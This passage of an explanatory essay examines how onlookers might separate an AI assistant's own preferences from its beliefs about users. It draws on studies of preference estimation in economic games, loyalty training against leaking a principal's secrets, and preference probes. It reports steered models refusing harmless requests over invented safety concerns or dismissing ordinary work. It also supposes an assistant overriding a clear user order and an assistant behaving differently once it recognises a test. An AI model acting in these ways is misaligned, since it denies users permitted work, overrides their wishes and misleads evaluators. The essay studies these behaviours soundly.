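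Suppose the onlooker does this, then shows the assistant one or more of the user's past bookings, all on Expedia. If each booking divides the assistant's odds that the user prefers Booking.com by 1.5, an assistant completely loyal to the user should switch to Expedia after the first. An assistant that favours Booking.com and gives its own disposition a weight of 0.4, as Omar did with night trains, should switch only after the fourth, when the odds fall below 0.2. This assumes that the assistant believes what it was told about other users and treats every booking alike. The onlooker can check whether it treats them alike by changing their number and order.

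Varying the user is just as easy. If the assistant chose Booking.com for a thousand invented users with different histories, that would show its choices didn't depend on those histories, but it could still be acting on a mistaken belief about travellers in general.

Paying for accurate predictions works less well with an assistant than with a human proxy. A scoring rule gives a person who wants the money a reason to report her beliefs honestly, but €10 is no obvious incentive to software. Developers could use the score as a reward in training, though that might change the assistant they meant to measure. The onlooker can still ask a fresh copy what Priya would want and compare its answer with what another copy books for her. If the answer and the booking differ, either the second copy overrode what it believed Priya wanted, or the two prompts led the copies to different beliefs.

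The own-account comparison is the most doubtful. A financial adviser loses her own money if she invests it badly. An assistant can answer "Which room would you choose for yourself?", but it won't stay in the room, and it may answer as it thinks a helpful assistant should or as a typical guest would.

Asking without mentioning a user doesn't separate an assistant's own dispositions from its model of the user. Gilg and colleagues found that Gemma's preferences with no persona prompt correlated at 0.975 with its preferences when told that it was a helpful assistant, so its choices without instructions were probably those of its default character. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question was itself a distinctive setting, with more formal and hedged reasoning than the Reddit post or the video script. Only the Reddit post's results differed more from those in other settings. So if an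 assistant makes the same booking "for itself" as for an unknown user, it may favour that site, or it may have been guessing about typical travellers both times.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

Priya can't tell from one poor booking whether her assistant gives too little weight to price or is bad at comparing prices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to estimate preferences and decision errors together. They knew which preferences the assistants were supposed to have because they had specified them in the instructions.

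The researchers wrote 24 profiles with different priorities, phrased like instructions a user might give. One profile's only priority was the player's own earnings, another's was the environment, and others combined concern for the other player, equality and the environment. One profile was indifferent to everything, and a control condition had no such instructions. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, then played three games with a computer-controlled partner whose strategy the researchers disclosed.

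In the *public goods game*, each of two players receives 10 tokens a round and can contribute some of them. A contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together, and contributions also help or harm the environment. In the second game, players must contribute enough to prevent a likely loss, and in the third they draw on a shared resource that can run out.

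Abels and colleagues assumed that the model values an outcome by this formula, which they divide by a constant that doesn't affect the ranking:

value = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *vE*

*X* and *Y* are the two players' earnings, and *E* is the effect on the environment. *m*, *q* and *v* are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of concern for money that goes to the partner. A negative *q* means the player likes inequality.

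Suppose one action leaves the model with 20 tokens, its partner with 10 and the environment unchanged, while another leaves them with 15 and 13 tokens and improves the environment by 4. A purely selfish player (*m* = 1, *a* = 0) values the actions at 20 and 15 and picks the first. A player that weighs money and the environment equally, and itself and its partner equally (*m* = *v* = *a* = 0.5), values them at 7.5 and 9 and picks the second.

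Models don't always pick the action with the highest value, so Abels and colleagues also estimated how consistently a model picks better actions, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead, how much it tends to repeat its own choices, and how often it picks at random. A low contribution could come from selfishness or from failing to think about later rounds. Their statistical method finds the combinations of preferences and other tendencies that make the observed choices most likely, and keeps the uncertainty about which combination is right.

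The method recovered extreme priorities well. Profiles told to care only about their own earnings had an average estimated *a* of 0.05, and those told to care only about their partner's had 0.93. Across all the priorities, the estimates correlated with the instructions at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. Intermediate priorities were harder to recover. Profiles that should have given money a weight of one-third or one-half had almost the same estimates, 0.47 and 0.48.

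The estimates also varied between games. For profiles that cared only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 in the loss-prevention game but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The models may have followed their instructions less faithfully in the shared-resource game. But taking less in that game also protects a player's earnings, so selfish and environmentalist players may make similar choices and be hard to tell apart.

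Abels and colleagues compared their method with a version that assumed the models had exactly the priorities in their instructions and attributed every departure to poor decision-making. The original method predicted new choices better. Its estimates from one game also usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming perfect play on the instructed priorities. So the models' departures from their instructions carried over from game to game, as an assistant's own dispositions might.

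The control condition is a reason to interpret such a finding cautiously. Given no instructions about priorities, all three models split money evenly between themselves and their partners in short questionnaire-style tasks, but gave weight almost only to their own earnings in the games. Without instructions, a model may assume that anyone playing a game wants to win tokens, and that anyone answering a questionnaire about sharing wants to look fair. In that case, both results reflect guesses about what the situation requires.

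Abels and colleagues also assumed that players have no mistaken beliefs about each other. They could do this because the models had access to their partner's strategy, but such beliefs would be present in most real negotiations. They used one wording for each profile and each game, and their formula left out motives such as a wish to keep promises. They also say that estimating preferences and decision-making together doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate them.

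### When an assistant resists its user

An onlooker learns very little about an assistant that agrees with whatever its user values. In the model of the three personal assistants, any assistant that gives its own disposition less than half the weight will follow a clear order. An assistant that refuses a clear order must therefore either strongly favour something else or be following some other rule, so it seems plausible that refusal reveals more about its values than anything else it does.

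This is right about agreement, but less clear when an assistant neither accepts nor rejects what a user wants and instead suggests another way of looking at it. A man asks for help writing a furious message to his sister, and the assistant suggests that he tell her he is hurt. The assistant may favour peace in families, or it may think he would prefer the gentler message once he had calmed down, and good friends make such suggestions for both reasons.

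An assistant's refusal would be strong evidence of its own disposition if nothing else could explain it. A human proxy may act out of legal duty or fear of blame, as when an executor pays a bequest she thinks is foolish. An assistant may refuse because of its developer's rules, and if training on those rules also shaped its disposition, it may not make sense to ask which one caused the refusal. We can still check whether the assistant refuses in cases the rules don't cover.

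Gilg and colleagues' steering experiments show that similar refusals can have opposite causes. When they steered Gemma away from favouring tasks, it refused harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. When they steered it strongly towards favouring tasks, it complied with 65% of harmful requests, up from none, but also turned down some ordinary work as beneath it. An observer who recorded only that Gemma had refused an ordinary request could not tell whether it was being timid or haughty. Gemma's explanation would help if the observer could trust it.

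An assistant's resistance to a request reveals most about its own dispositions when the request is clear and harmless and no rule forbids it. If Priya says "Book it on Expedia" and the assistant books on Booking.com anyway, she learns something about the assistant that she wouldn't learn from its refusal to help with a crime. Such cases are probably rare, and even then the assistant may have misread the page.

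### Training an assistant to be loyal

Resisting other people on the user's behalf is a different matter. Suppose Priya's assistant is negotiating the rent on a flat, and the landlord asks how flexible she is. If the assistant tells him her maximum, it is being honest and helpful to him at Priya's expense. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models not to do this.

They wrote 10,298 scenarios of two kinds. In the first, the assistant negotiates or applies for something on the principal's behalf, and the other side tries to discover private facts. After each reply, another language model without access to those facts tries to infer them. The assistant's reward is its score for progress on the task minus half the leakage. Leakage is the share of private facts the other side could recover, weighted by seriousness. A reply that scores 0.67 for progress and leaks 40% of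 the facts earns 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47.

In the second kind, the assistant reads a mixture of sound evidence and manipulation, such as fake endorsements, and then chooses for the principal, for example between investments. It earns a reward for making the choice the sound evidence supports and for citing that evidence.

The table shows results for three small models before training, when prompted to reason about loyalty, and after training. Leakage should be low and correct choices high.

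| Model | Leakage: before | Leakage: prompted | Leakage: trained | Correct choices: before | Correct choices: prompted | Correct choices: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 54.2% | 19.0% | 53.7% | 73.2% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 56.5% | 13.0% | 51.6% | 54.4% | 80.5% |

The trained models also made more progress on their tasks, so they weren't protecting secrets just by being unhelpful. They didn't seem to be protecting them by lying, either. In samples of 500 replies from each model, at most 3.1% contained a false or misleading statement, and the rate was similar before and after training.

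Training clearly changed what the models did for their principals, but it may not have made them care more about the principals' interests. An assistant can give away a client's budget because it tends to answer anyone who asks, which is a disposition, or because it doesn't see what the other side could infer, which is a lack of skill. Prompting Qwen and Marin to be loyal barely reduced leakage. Qwen also leaked 22.6 percentage points more when a judge in training compared its replies directly with the list of private facts and no one tried to infer those facts from the replies. Both results suggest that learning what a reply gives away was an important part of the improvement.

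The fake endorsements are even less informative about the assistant's disposition. An assistant that believes a fake endorsement will recommend the wrong fund while trying to serve its client, like the Canadian advisers who believed in expensive funds. Learning to ignore the endorsement corrects the assistant's beliefs about the funds without changing its attitude to the client.

The effects of training carried over to new situations. Against a different opponent, Qwen kept 86.5% of its reduction in leakage and Llama kept 82.5%. On a separate test of loyalty, Qwen's rate of harmful failures fell from 41.7% to 12.0%. These results make it more likely that the models learned a general tendency than that they memorised replies, but the tendency could be loyalty or merely secrecy. The scenarios rewarded the assistant for protecting facts that the other side could exploit, so loyalty and secrecy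 would have earned much the same reward.

A user with unusual wishes would help distinguish an assistant's own dispositions from its model of the user. Suppose Priya hates haggling and tells her assistant to give the landlord her maximum at once, so that she doesn't waste time on flats she can't afford. A loyal assistant would do so, but one that had learned to keep budgets secret might hold back. Priya would then have reason to think that its training had given it a disposition of its own.

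### Tests an assistant might recognise

All these experiments assume that an assistant behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. But a question that allows only the answers A and B is unlike anything Priya would type. If an assistant can tell that researchers are testing it, it may choose what they would approve of, as a surrogate might if she knew an ethics committee would read her answers. Repeating the test can measure more precisely how the assistant behaves in tests, but it can't show whether the assistant behaves the same way elsewhere.

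Researchers can reduce the problem by placing the choice inside ordinary work, as some did by having models search for products, and by comparing the results with records of real use. Neither method removes it, because an assistant might recognise even a realistic test, and records of real use rarely show what the user wanted.

A probe that looks for preferences inside the model also needs checking. Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted Qwen's choices even better than Gemma's, yet steering with it did not produce a similar effect in Qwen. It may have picked up something that accompanies Qwen's preferences without causing its choices, or the steering method may not suit Qwen's design. The probe also gave higher scores to true statements than to false ones, so it may detect something broader than preference, such as approval or agreement. Several unrelated probes could predict the same choices,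 and Gilg and colleagues say theirs is not the only one.

The probe also learned to detect preferences from the model's choices between tasks. If Gemma made those choices partly by guessing what a user would want from an assistant, the probe learned to detect that guess as well. Researchers could train one probe on the assistant's predictions of what particular users want and another on its choices when users say they don't mind, then steer with each to see which changes the bookings. The second probe would still depend on the assistant believing those users.
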